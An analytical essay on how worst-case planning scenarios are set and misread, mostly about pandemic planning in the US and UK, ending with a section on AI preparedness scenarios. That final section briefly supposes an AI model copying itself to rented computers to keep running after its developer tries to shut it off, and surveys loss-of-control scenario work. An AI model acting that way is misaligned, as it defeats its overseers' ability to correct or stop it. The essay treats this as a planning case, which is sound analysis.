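The US government's *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) describes 15 emergencies, from a nuclear explosion to contaminated food. Federal agencies wanted the smallest number of credible events that would show what responders needed to be able to do, and did not claim that each was a worst case. According to Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016), the influenza scenario involved 87,000 deaths, 300,000 hospital admissions and costs of $70 billion to $160 billion.

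These figures closely resemble a projection by three CDC scientists. *The Economic Impact of Pandemic Influenza in the United States* (Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda, 2003) estimated 89,000 to 207,000 deaths, 314,000 to 734,000 hospital admissions, and costs of about $71 billion to $167 billion. The planners seem to have kept the whole range of costs but used only the lowest estimates of deaths and admissions. If so, many emergency managers saw only the projection's mildest case.

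The 2009 pandemic killed about 12,500 Americans, a seventh of the number in the scenario. COVID-19 killed about 13 times the scenario's number. The scenario would therefore have seemed pessimistic in 2010 but far too mild in 2023.

An article in DomPrep, a publication for emergency managers, called the government's assumptions "irresponsibly optimistic". It was written in late 2019, without hindsight, and was right about the number of deaths, where it was more accurate than the government. It was less accurate than the government about how survivors would behave. It expected lorry drivers to refuse to deliver food and hungry people to turn to looting and violence, but no such collapse followed in 2020.

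Other American agencies used very different numbers. In its 2005 plan, HHS assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and estimated 209,000 deaths if the virus resembled those of 1957 and 1968, or 1.9 million if it resembled that of 1918. Even the lower figure was well above the 1968 toll of about 34,000 American deaths, which is equivalent to about 50,000 in the 2005 population. CDC later estimated 48,000 to 72,000 deaths for a moderate pandemic and 1.3 million or more for a very severe one. The SNRA project team, which assessed national risks in 2015, had a best estimate of 154,000 deaths and a high estimate of 230,000.

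COVID-19 killed nearly five times as many Americans as the 2015 high estimate, but fewer than either of the most severe scenarios. The official figures ranged from 48,000 to 1.9 million deaths, and the actual toll was within that range. The planners deserve little credit for this, because a range this wide would include most pandemics, and a hospital manager couldn't tell from it which number to plan for.

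### The scenario that reality overtook

Within three months, infections in England had exceeded the worst case that British modellers and ministers agreed in July 2020. That scenario assumed that the government would act in mid-September to stop infections rising. On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown and the closure of bars and restaurants. Birch notes that they adopted only one, advice to work from home, and added weaker measures of their own. By 14 October SPI-M-O estimated that between 43,000 and 74,000 people a day were catching the virus in England, compared with 12,000 to 13,000 a day throughout October in the scenario.

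Bradley and Roussos explain why such a scenario can fail even if the modellers understand the disease. The spread of a virus depends on what the government does, but the government waits for the modelling before it decides. Modellers can't assign the decision a probability as if it were a random event, because their own work is supposed to influence it, so they agreed the values of R with officials. A true worst case would also have allowed for ministers choosing weaker measures, or for strong measures failing.

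The scenario failed even though its death toll was close to the official count. The BBC reported in August 2020 that the scenario included about 85,000 deaths over the winter. The official count rose from 41,650 on 1 September to 124,288 on 1 March, an increase of about 82,600. Infections ran far ahead of the scenario in the autumn and a more contagious variant then spread, but in January ministers imposed a stricter lockdown than the scenario assumed, with schools closed to most pupils. These errors largely cancelled out in the death toll, but a hospital that had relied on the scenario in October would still have been short of beds.

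### When measures work

When preventive measures work, a sound scenario looks exaggerated. During COVID-19 people called this the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had coined the phrase in 1981 to describe how a measure can help a population greatly while offering little to each person.

The March 2020 scenario shows the difficulty. SAGE's figure of 520,000 deaths was 12.5 times the official count on 1 September. Let e be the factor by which a scenario overstates the deaths that would occur if nobody responded, and m the share of those deaths that the response prevents. Then

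scenario deaths / actual deaths = e / (1 − m)

If lockdown and other precautions prevented 92% of the deaths, the scenario was accurate. If they prevented half, it was about six times too high, and if they prevented 95%, it was too low. We can't tell from the death count alone which of these is true, so whether people find the scenario reasonable or hysterical will depend on whether they already believe that lockdowns work.

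The scenario assumed nearly the right fatality rate but far more infections than occurred. In the summer of 2020, researchers at Imperial College London tested about 100,000 adults in England for antibodies. They estimated that 6% had been infected, compared with 80% in the scenario, and that about 0.9% of those infected had died, compared with 1%. Almost the whole gap between 520,000 and 41,650 deaths therefore came from the number of infections, which the lockdown was meant to reduce.

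Planners can check the assumed speed of spread against the weeks before people responded. Birch cites later modelling which suggests that 20,000 to 28,000 people in England had caught the virus by 2 March 2020 and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March, when the lockdown began. That growth implies that infections doubled every 3.1 to 3.4 days. SAGE had assumed 4 to 6 days, so the scenario was too mild about the speed of spread, although its total was 12.5 times the recorded toll.

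This method has limits. Some inputs also change with the response, since better treatment lowers the fatality rate, and nobody can observe how many people would have caught the virus without any precautions. The modellers can also put the actual measures into their original model and run it again. If the new result matches events, they modelled the disease correctly and only the assumed response was wrong. But they have to leave the rest of the model unchanged, because it is easy to make an old model fit once the outcome is known.

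Forecasters can also use the prevention paradox to excuse a failed prediction of disaster, by claiming that their warning prevented the disaster. That claim was partly true for Ebola but plainly false for the 1976 swine flu. Anyone who makes it should be able to say which measure prevented the harm and show that it came early enough.

### Scoring only the scenarios that came true

Another approach is to check the accuracy of only those scenarios whose assumptions turned out to be true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did this on a large scale. From December 2020 it asked several research teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same assumptions. Each round of projections usually had four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and whether people kept or abandoned their precautions.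 Each team gave a range of outcomes with probabilities, and the hub combined the teams' projections.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated nearly 1.8 million of these national and state projections. They found that the scenarios' assumptions stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until an unanticipated variant made them obsolete. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single team's, and its ranges contained the actual numbers about as often as they were supposed to. When the assumptions failed, performance varied widely.

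So the modellers were not systematically pessimistic about what would follow from their assumptions. This is good evidence because it separates the quality of the models from the choice of scenarios, and the teams had published their numbers beforehand. It does not show that the scenarios were well chosen. New variants were the main reason for excluding a period, and they often caused large waves. A score that leaves out those periods tests the models in ordinary times, not during the surprises that worst-case planning is for.

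The results also suggest that a planner who writes a scenario during an emergency will probably have to replace it within about five months. The UK's July 2020 scenario was meant to last eight months, but its assumptions failed in the second month.

### How many pandemics a test would need

None of this shows whether a scenario is set at the right level. If its authors say that one pandemic in twenty should be worse, the direct test is to wait and count. The chance that n pandemics in a row all stay below a sound scenario is 0.95ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians reject a claim when the evidence would have less than a 5% chance of arising if the claim were true. The number of pandemics needed is therefore

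n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

which rounds up to 59. With four pandemics a century, that takes nearly 1,500 years.

| Stated chance that a pandemic is worse | Milder pandemics in a row needed to reject it | Years at four a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 8 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 725 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1,475 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7,475 |

Even then, the test would detect only large errors. If the true chance were one in fifty instead of one in twenty, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of the 59 pandemics was worse than the scenario, in which case the test would not detect the error.

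Excessive optimism in a scenario is much easier to detect than excessive pessimism. If a sound scenario has a one-in-twenty chance of being too mild for any given pandemic, the chance that two or more of five pandemics are worse than the scenario is only 2.3%, so two would be enough to reject the claim that it is sound. No pandemic since 1918 has killed 750,000 people in the UK, but one would expect that whether the British influenza scenario is sound or far too pessimistic.

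Planners could make their scenarios easier to test by publishing a whole distribution instead of one level. The distribution would include a level that only one pandemic in ten should fall below, which is about 1,500 deaths in the lognormal example. If the distribution is right, there is a 1% chance that the next two pandemics will both fall below that level, so two such pandemics would be enough to reject the distribution. Planners could therefore find out within decades that a distribution is far too severe, whereas a single worst case can go unrefuted for centuries.

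Some of the advice that followed COVID-19 would make it harder to test scenarios against what happened. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the UK's risk assessment in 2021, recommended relying less on likelihood to set priorities because it is difficult to estimate. Hallett agrees, and argues that governments should plan for unlikely events too. This is a reasonable way to stop officials from ignoring rare disasters, but they should still publish each scenario's probability, even if they give it less weight. Without a stated probability, no one can use later events to judge whether a scenario was too pessimistic or too optimistic.

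### Which failures people remember

People who argue that experts always exaggerate tend to cite the same cases, such as swine flu in 1976 and 2009, and Ebola in 2014. In each case, officials began by announcing a frightening number. When the disaster didn't come, journalists could quote the announcement alongside the outcome.

Scenarios that were too mild are harder to find afterwards than those that were too severe. Before COVID-19, few people outside government had heard of the 200 deaths in the emerging-disease scenario. Hallett's inquiry could compare the three assessments because it had legal powers to obtain documents, and it disclosed more than 18,000 of them to the participants. If planners never considered a danger, there is no number to compare with the outcome. A list of past predictions of disaster therefore includes the false alarms but omits many of the disasters that nobody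 predicted.

Selective reporting can make sound planning look badly biased. Suppose planners write 100 scenarios, each with a one-in-twenty chance that the actual event will be worse, and 95 of the events turn out milder than planned for. If newspapers revisit 30 of those 95 cases and only one of the five in which the event was worse, readers will see 30 overestimates for every underestimate. The true ratio is 19 to 1, which is not a sign of bias because it follows from the level of severity the planners chose.

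After a catastrophe, the distortion can go the other way, because an inquiry looks for warnings that officials ignored and has no reason to count the ones they were right to ignore. A complete list of risks drawn up in advance would correct both errors, and the UK already has one in its risk register.

Pooling the register's 95 risks would also provide evidence sooner. Suppose each scenario has a 2% chance of occurring in five years. About two of the 95 should occur in that period. The chance that none occurs is 15% over five years and about 2% over ten. A decade with none of these events would suggest that the likelihoods were too high on average. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they aren't, since a severe storm can also cause a flood and a power cut. Assessors would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an occurrence, and pandemic scenarios that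 are too severe could cancel out cyber scenarios that are too mild in an average.

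## What goes wrong when the worst case is treated as the forecast

A sound planning scenario can still do harm if people mistake it for a forecast, as journalists and governments have done.

### From the briefing to the headline

On 16 July 2009 Liam Donaldson, then England's chief medical officer, told journalists that the health service was planning for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu. He said this was not a prediction and that there were too few cases to give "even ballpark figures". Laurance (2009) reported this in The Independent the next day and included the caveat in the second paragraph, but the headline, *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, omitted both the caveat and "up to".

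The article also gave a range of 19,000 to 65,000 deaths. Both figures were for a pandemic in which 30% of the population fell ill, the highest attack rate that officials were considering, and only the fatality rate differed. A table that the BBC published the same day included a figure of 3,100 deaths, for a pandemic in which 5% of people fell ill. A newspaper reader who took the range to run from best case to worst case could have understood the caveat and still expected at least 19,000 deaths, whereas the recorded toll was 457.

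Donaldson had good reason not to guess, but this left journalists with no number to print except the worst case. Hine found that he had taken great care over the caveat and that several journalists had reported the figures responsibly. Even so, people came to believe that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. They often took "planning assumptions" to mean likely events. Many also already expected a catastrophe, because the government had named pandemic influenza the country's greatest threat the year before.

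After the first wave, the government's modellers could forecast the second very accurately, but according to Hine officials never used those forecasts in public, because they were still concentrating on the planning assumptions. So the public heard only the worst case, while most people who caught the virus had a mild illness. Hine thought this gap could have damaged the government's credibility, but she didn't find that it had, since there was little public dissent and surveys showed people were very satisfied with the amount of information they received.

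### Plans for only one kind of pandemic

Officials, like newspaper readers, can mistake the worst case for the forecast. *How should we plan for pandemics?* (Doshi, BMJ, 2009) argued that four years of preparing for a catastrophe had led governments to treat swine flu as an unfolding disaster. The World Health Organization's description of a pandemic included "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until early May 2009, when the WHO deleted the phrase. In Britain, Hine found that the government had based its communications strategy on bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

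Doshi thought alarm also distorted the data. The United States declared a public health emergency on 26 April 2009, when it had 20 confirmed cases and no deaths. Over the next week, the number of samples laboratories reported testing rose almost sevenfold. The share that tested positive for influenza climbed for eight weeks to 40%, but some of this rise may have come from changes in which patients doctors tested and which samples laboratories screened out. Doctors in Sweden tested 79 travellers with suspicious symptoms and found the new virus in only four, while 40 had viruses other than influenza. Officials who expect a disaster may therefore order more tests, find more cases and feel that events have confirmed their fears.

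Doshi complained that governments had planned almost entirely for another pandemic like the one in 1918. As a remedy, he proposed sorting epidemics by how many people they infect and how ill most of those people become. The 1918 pandemic infected many people and made many of them severely ill. SARS was severe but infected only about 8,100 people. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 infected many people, most of them mildly.

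The classification is useful for writing plans but harder to use at the start of an outbreak, when nobody knows how severe the disease is. It also makes some epidemics look less dangerous than they were. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were mild for most patients, but Hine gives an estimate that together they killed between one and four million people worldwide. SARS may have infected few people partly because governments isolated patients and quarantined their contacts. Doshi blames the response for losses of at least $18 billion, but a weaker response might have allowed SARS to spread much further. He accepted that people would judge the precautions worthwhile if swine flu became severe.

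### The climate scenario called "business as usual"

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute over RCP8.5, the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that modellers published in 2011. The number means that the gases would trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Its emissions were near the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available in which governments adopt no climate policy. Researchers needed a no-policy case to measure the benefits of cutting emissions, and many used RCP8.5. Scientific papers and news stories then began to call it "business as usual", which presented a pathway near the top of the range as the expected one.

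In January 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues, in a comment in *Nature*, to stop calling the emissions pathway RCP8.5 "business as usual". They wrote that the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It generally required the world to burn five times as much coal by the end of the century, more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with almost 5°C in RCP8.5. They also worried that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme warming would make people think the problem was hopeless.

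Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario later that year. They calculated that total global carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 figure, and that RCP8.5 would remain the closest match until about 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match depended on emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. Their argument about what is likely seems stronger. But a high pathway is still useful, because warming could reach high levels even with lower emissions if forests and thawing soils release more carbon than expected, and an engineer designing a sea wall needs to know about unlikely outcomes.

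In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, said emissions as high as those in the RCP8.5 scenario had a low likelihood but did not rule them out. The high case in the scenarios designed for the next round of climate models has lower emissions than RCP8.5's successor.

### Does a plan for the worst cover everything milder?

Planners often assume that if they are ready for the worst, they are ready for anything less. This is true of some preparations. By August 2009, every region of England and Wales had plans for handling up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and those plans would also have worked for 457. Birch identifies this assumption as the main official reason for using reasonable worst cases, but he thinks the UK's response to COVID-19 shows how dangerous the assumption is when officials are choosing a strategy.

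On 18 February 2020 SAGE concluded that contact tracing would no longer be useful once the virus was spreading steadily in the UK. A draft paper of 26 February compared several ways to slow the epidemic. It noted that using only some of them would make a second wave in the autumn less likely, and that this "might be the preferred outcome for the NHS". It also warned that in the reasonable worst case, hospitals would probably run out of beds well before the peak.

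By 2 March SAGE's modelling group thought it highly likely that the virus was spreading steadily. Three days later SAGE supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, then isolating vulnerable people about two weeks later. It did not recommend closing schools or asking everyone to keep their distance. A draft of 9 March went further and said that using only some of the available measures "would be ideal". It included a sketch of two epidemics. Moderate measures led to one broad wave that ended by the summer. Very strict measures led to hardly any epidemic in the spring but an enormous one in the autumn, after the government had lifted the measures.

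SAGE's pessimistic assumptions made the autumn wave look inevitable, so strict measures seemed to achieve only a delay. But a delay could save many lives if a vaccine arrived, contact tracing worked or people kept some of their new habits.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assumption about vaccines. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody were immune and people took no precautions, as SAGE estimated in early March. The epidemic starts to shrink once about 58% of the population (1 − 1/2.4) is immune. In a standard model, an unchecked epidemic infects about 88%, because many people are already infectious when it passes that point. Ideal moderate measures would slow the epidemic just enough for it to end at 58%. In a population of 67 million with an infection fatality rate of 1%, about 390,000 people would die with ideal moderate measures and about 590,000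 with none. Suppose also that strict measures limit infections to 10% of the population if a vaccine arrives in time.

| | No vaccine in time | Vaccine in time |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate measures in spring | 390,000 deaths | 390,000 deaths |
| Strict measures in spring | 590,000 deaths | 67,000 deaths |

The vaccine makes no difference under the moderate strategy, because the epidemic ends before the vaccine arrives. A planner who assumes there will be no vaccine looks only at the middle column and chooses moderate measures. But strict measures lead to fewer deaths on average if the chance of a vaccine is more than about 38%. These made-up figures make the moderate strategy look better than it would be in practice, because they assume officials can steer the epidemic precisely and hospitals can treat everyone. They also leave out the harm that strict measures do to schooling, incomes and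 mental health.

On 16 March SAGE discussed a paper in which a team at Imperial College London projected that, even with moderate measures, the need for critical care beds would be at least eight times the supply. The team also proposed an option that SAGE's published papers had not considered, in which the government would impose strict measures, relax them when cases fell and reimpose them when cases rose, until a vaccine was available. Schools would be closed about two-thirds of the time for at least 18 months. Birch thinks this option explains the change of strategy better than the figures on beds do, because SAGE had known for weeks that beds would probably run out. On 18 March SAGE supported closing schools, which closed two days later, and a national lockdown began on 23 March.

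Critics have accused SAGE of not being cautious enough. Birch disagrees, because SAGE was trying hard to avoid the disaster it had in mind, a second wave in the autumn.

Birch argues that the UK's terrible second wave doesn't vindicate the original strategy, because that winter epidemic still left the country well short of the immunity needed to stop the virus. Another wave followed in the summer of 2021, even though many people had been vaccinated by then. An epidemic large enough to end by itself would therefore have been much bigger than the winter one.

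A harder objection is that surprises can also be bad. If a more dangerous variant had evolved, the country might have regretted not building up immunity earlier. Birch sees no principled reason for models to include a lucky vaccine but not an unlucky mutation, and no strategy does well against every possible surprise. He therefore wants advisers to tell ministers which surprises the advice leaves out and when ministers would seriously regret following it. In early March 2020, SAGE could have told ministers that its preferred strategy might lead to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths if suppressing the virus proved possible.

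### Sizing a hospital ward and choosing a national policy

Bradley and Roussos explain why planning around a worst case can be right for a hospital but wrong for a government. A regional health manager has to decide how many beds to free for COVID-19 patients. She can cancel routine operations, which harms some patients, but running out of beds would be so much worse that she may reasonably prepare for the worst case. Her decision has little effect on how many people nationwide catch the virus.

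The worst case in an epidemic depends on what the government chooses. Suppose the worst plausible outcome is 500,000 deaths if it does little and 100,000 if it orders a lockdown. Before ministers decide, there is no single worst case for them to respond to. If they treat 500,000 deaths as a fact about the world and choose the lockdown as the best response, they have assumed the consequence of a policy they are about to reject. Bradley and Roussos call this confusing the state of the world in which a government adopts a policy with the consequence of adopting it.

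Their argument doesn't rule out all reasoning about worst cases. Ministers could work out a separate worst case for each policy and compare 500,000 deaths under one with 100,000 under another. But choosing the policy with the least bad worst case is the maximin rule, which ignores how likely the outcomes are. Ministers would also have to count more than deaths. SAGE ranked its scenarios by infections, hospital admissions and deaths, but Bradley and Roussos point out that the worst case for physical health may not be the worst overall once incomes and mental health are included.

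A single scenario also leaves out information that ministers need. Bradley and Roussos compare a situation where plausible values of R range from 1 to 3 with one where they range from 2 to 3. The worst case is an R of 3 in both, but mild restrictions might be enough in the first, where R could be close to 1, and would almost certainly fail in the second. Bradley and Roussos want scientists to report the whole range and how confident they are in it, as climate scientists already do.

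### What it costs to prepare for too much

The largest expense in 2009 was medicines and vaccines. On 11 May, two weeks after the first British cases, ministers decided to buy enough vaccine for 45% of the population and to consider buying enough for the rest if the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Three days later the health secretary told Parliament that the government intended to buy enough for everyone, and ministers confirmed this in June. Scientists then expected each person to need two doses, but trials in October showed that one was enough.

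The government had contracts with two manufacturers. Baxter had agreed to a clause that let the government cancel, but GlaxoSmithKline had not. The government ordered 90 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline, including 30 million in case production fell short. In April 2010 the company agreed to deliver only about 35 million.

Hine estimates that preparing for the pandemic cost about £655 million and responding to it cost £587 million, which together is about £20 for each person in the UK. These figures come from her review rather than an audit, and some cover only England. The preparations included stockpiles that the government could keep for a later pandemic.

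She judged the preparations good value and refused to criticise ministers for ordering vaccine for everyone. She thought the right question was how much to pay for insurance against a severe virus, and that calling the purchase a waste relied heavily on hindsight. A rough calculation supports her. If preventing a death is worth £1.6 million, about the figure British transport planners used at the time, the response had to prevent 370 deaths on average to be worth its cost. If there was a one-in-twenty chance of 65,000 deaths, and the response could have prevented 11% of them, it was worth the money even if it achieved nothing the other nineteen times.

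But this shows only that the programme as a whole was worth buying, and ministers also had to decide how many doses to order. The last few million doses are useful only if almost everybody wants to be vaccinated. The government's behavioural scientists could have estimated how many people would, but officials didn't ask them. In north-east England only 41% of health and social care workers took the vaccine, though more would probably have wanted it if the virus had been deadlier. Ministers told Hine that covering the whole population was the only decision they felt comfortable making. They first made it before officials had set out the full range of options.

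The response also occupied skilled staff who could have been doing something more useful. During the first two months, health workers met direct flights from Mexico and traced the contacts of each case, which took longer and used more staff than their managers had expected. Many people told Hine that this had slowed the virus, but nobody could show that it had.

The bills in 2020 were far larger, and much of the spending resulted from having prepared too little. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the UK had spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment between February and July. At 2019 prices, the same items would have cost £2.5 billion. Most of the extra £10 billion was spent because other countries were trying to buy masks and gowns at the same time. A larger stockpile bought in quieter years would have been much cheaper, provided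 the equipment had not expired.

Ventilators are closer to a case of over-preparation. Ministers ordered them in March, fearing that hospitals would need many more than they did. The auditors found that the government spent £569 million on them, and that most arrived after the first peak and went into reserve. The order may still have been sensible, because a patient who needs a ventilator and can't get one will usually die.

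### False alarms and trust

Doshi argued that people who see officials overreact may ignore the next warning, but he had no data to support this. Tornado warnings in the United States provide better evidence because there are enough of them for researchers to compare places with more and fewer false alarms. About three in four warnings are not followed by a tornado in the area they cover.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in places that have recently had more false alarms. When the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. This fits the idea that people stop taking shelter, although the researchers counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

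JungKyu Rhys Lim and two colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2019, after surveying more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Most people didn't know the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. But people don't always do what they say they will, so these answers don't refute the casualty figures. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may lead to deaths but that the public is more forgiving than officials fear.

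It is hard to say how far this applies to pandemics. Taking shelter from a tornado takes a few minutes, and people in the affected states hear several warnings a year. A pandemic warning might come once in a decade, and following it might mean giving up months of normal life. People might remember the experience better, or they might have forgotten it by the next warning.

People who mistake a worst case for a forecast will think officials raised a false alarm when the worst case doesn't happen. Officials in 2009 never said that 65,000 people would die, so the mild outcome did not prove them wrong, but someone who had read only the headline would remember a failed prediction.

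### Attempts to correct it

Hine noticed that officials who lack information in an emergency tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. They could instead plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She did not say which approach was better, but her first recommendation was that ministers choose between them deliberately and early.

Whether to prepare early or wait for evidence of severity probably depends on how long each preparation takes. A new influenza vaccine takes four to six months to produce, so a government that waits will get the vaccine too late. Expanding a telephone advice line can wait because it takes only a few days. Changing course also works only if officials can respond faster than the disease spreads. In March 2020 infections were doubling roughly every three days, so a two-week delay in noticing and responding meant about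 25 times as many infections.

In her 2010 review, Hine also asked the health departments to reconsider the term "reasonable worst case". She wanted SAGE to publish its forecasts regularly, so that no single number would be big news and people could see estimates change as scientists learned more. She also asked the government's vaccine advisers to prepare strategies for mild as well as severe pandemics.

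Ten years later, the government had made limited progress. SAGE began publishing its minutes in late May 2020, after the first wave had peaked. According to Birch, SAGE's early advice still relied too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions.

In July 2024, according to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. It said they should consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences, and how several emergencies might make each other worse. The inquiry also called for a national strategy that keeps responses proportionate and for "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the government's plans.

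A wider range of scenarios would have helped in February 2020 if one had included a vaccine. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry did not ask for a probability for each scenario. Without probabilities, a cautious official may pick the most severe scenario, and a journalist may do the same, as happened with the Omicron projections of December 2021. A hospital manager with five scenarios still has to decide how many beds to free. Producing more scenarios also takes more work, which was one reason officials gave for having so few before 2020.

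All four governments have responded to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In July 2025 the UK government published a separate analysis of chronic risks, which develop over years, partly meeting the inquiry's request to assess long-term dangers. Officials who plan for pandemics have listed variations on their main scenario since 2022, before the inquiry reported, but they kept a single scenario as the standard. The 2026 National Risk Register still rates the likelihood of "reasonable worst cases", a term Hine wanted the health departments to reconsider by March 2011.

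## How AI preparedness scenarios are written, and where pessimism could enter

An AI preparedness scenario describes an emergency caused by artificial intelligence so that a government or company can plan its response. For example, criminals might use an AI model to shut down a power grid, or a model might copy itself to rented computers and keep running after its developer tries to switch it off. People who write these scenarios face many of the same problems as pandemic planners, but they have much less evidence because AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic.

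### Who writes the scenarios

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines from a Chinese standards committee that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

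The UK's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, not an acute emergency, so it has no AI counterpart to the influenza scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the rules of the underlying assessment. It says the assessment requires a likelihood for every risk, looks only two years ahead for emerging risks, and excludes anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. That threshold is equivalent to the old minimum of 1 in 20,000 over five years, which the 2026 guide has dropped. It would not exclude many AI scenarios anyway, since some forecasts put their likelihood far above it. The requirement for a likelihood is probably the greater obstacle.

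Policy institutes have partly filled the gap. In autumn 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published work on preparing for AI security incidents, and RAND, an American research institute, outlined how to plan for losing control of an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues find that such studies cover one kind of emergency in depth and leave out the rest.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected 12 loss-of-control scenarios from earlier publications. They graded the scenarios by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop, from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, to human extinction, but gave no likelihoods. They worried that without a clear definition of loss of control, people would "cry wolf" over minor events.

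Definitions of loss of control vary widely. A US Senate bill would include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which could describe a fairly trivial fault. Other definitions require that humans have no clear way to regain control, which is far worse and presumably far rarer. Combining the likelihood of events that meet the broad definition with the harm of those that meet the narrow one will overstate the risk.

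AI developers mostly write their scenarios as thresholds. In their safety frameworks, they describe a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promise to add particular safeguards if a model acquires it. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice commit to defining at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimating when a model might pass it.

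Some developers also rehearse emergencies in private. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. But many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months, so for them the scenario is close to a forecast.

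### Planning without likelihoods

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare for AI emergencies without first ranking them by likelihood. They ask what abilities a government would need in many different emergencies, and which of those abilities would help in most of them. Defence planners call this capability-based planning.

The team chose four classes of emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each class they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a human approves the crucial action. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for published scenarios to fit each one. If more than one scenario fit, they took the more severe. Their library has 28 scenarios.

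For each scenario, they ask whether a given capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and how much harm its use would do to others. A government can apply its own decision rule to these ratings. It might look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or for ones that guard against only the worst scenarios.

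The results so far are a demonstration in which the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities and nobody outside the team took part. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The capabilities that only the worst scenarios required were all ways of containing AI models, the services that run them and the computers they run on. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that lacked one of them might fail even if it had the other 11.

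This method doesn't estimate a death toll, so planners can't inflate one by combining pessimistic inputs, but the choice of scenarios can still be pessimistic. Suppose three candidates fit a combination, and each is equally likely to be at any of the team's three levels of severity. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being at the top level, but choosing the most severe puts a top-level scenario in the library 70% of the time. In practice, the team classified only 7 of their scenarios as existential, so this rule has not filled the library with them.

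Covering every combination also gives unlikely conditions as much space as likely ones. One of the questions for loss of control is whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves in a repeating cycle, so about half of those scenarios assume they have. This is a sensible way to test a plan in varied conditions, but the proportion is not an estimate of how likely such self-improvement is. The team concede that unless someone weights the scenarios, the mix of scenarios in the library acts as the weighting. They also found that most of their scenarios fit the UK government's "Take-off" picture of AI in 2030 better than its "Slow Burn" one.

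American planners had this problem twenty years ago. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them. Mengesha and colleagues also have to choose what to include, but they state their choices in advance, so a critic can replace a question and see whether the priorities change.

### Putting numbers on a scenario

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. In 2024 the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked them what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. One team would write detailed catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would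 estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The teams would repeat the process regularly.

Underwriters argue that past losses include only the kinds of event that have already occurred. Suppose familiar AI incidents happen ten times a year and cost £10 million each, for a total of £100 million a year. A scenario with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a £500 billion loss adds £500 million to the average annual loss, so leaving it out would understate that average by a factor of six. But if the underwriters mistakenly put the chance at 1 in 100, their estimate would be £5.1 billion instead of £600 million, and almost all of it would depend on one guess about an event nobody has seen.

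Separate teams would prevent the scenario writers from exaggerating the probability of their own scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism by limiting the weight given to implausible stories. This is doubtful, because vivid detail tends to make a scenario seem more likely, and the underwriters would be reading very detailed scenarios. The Atlanta exercise doesn't show that underwriters can judge the probabilities either, since they were asked to estimate only losses.

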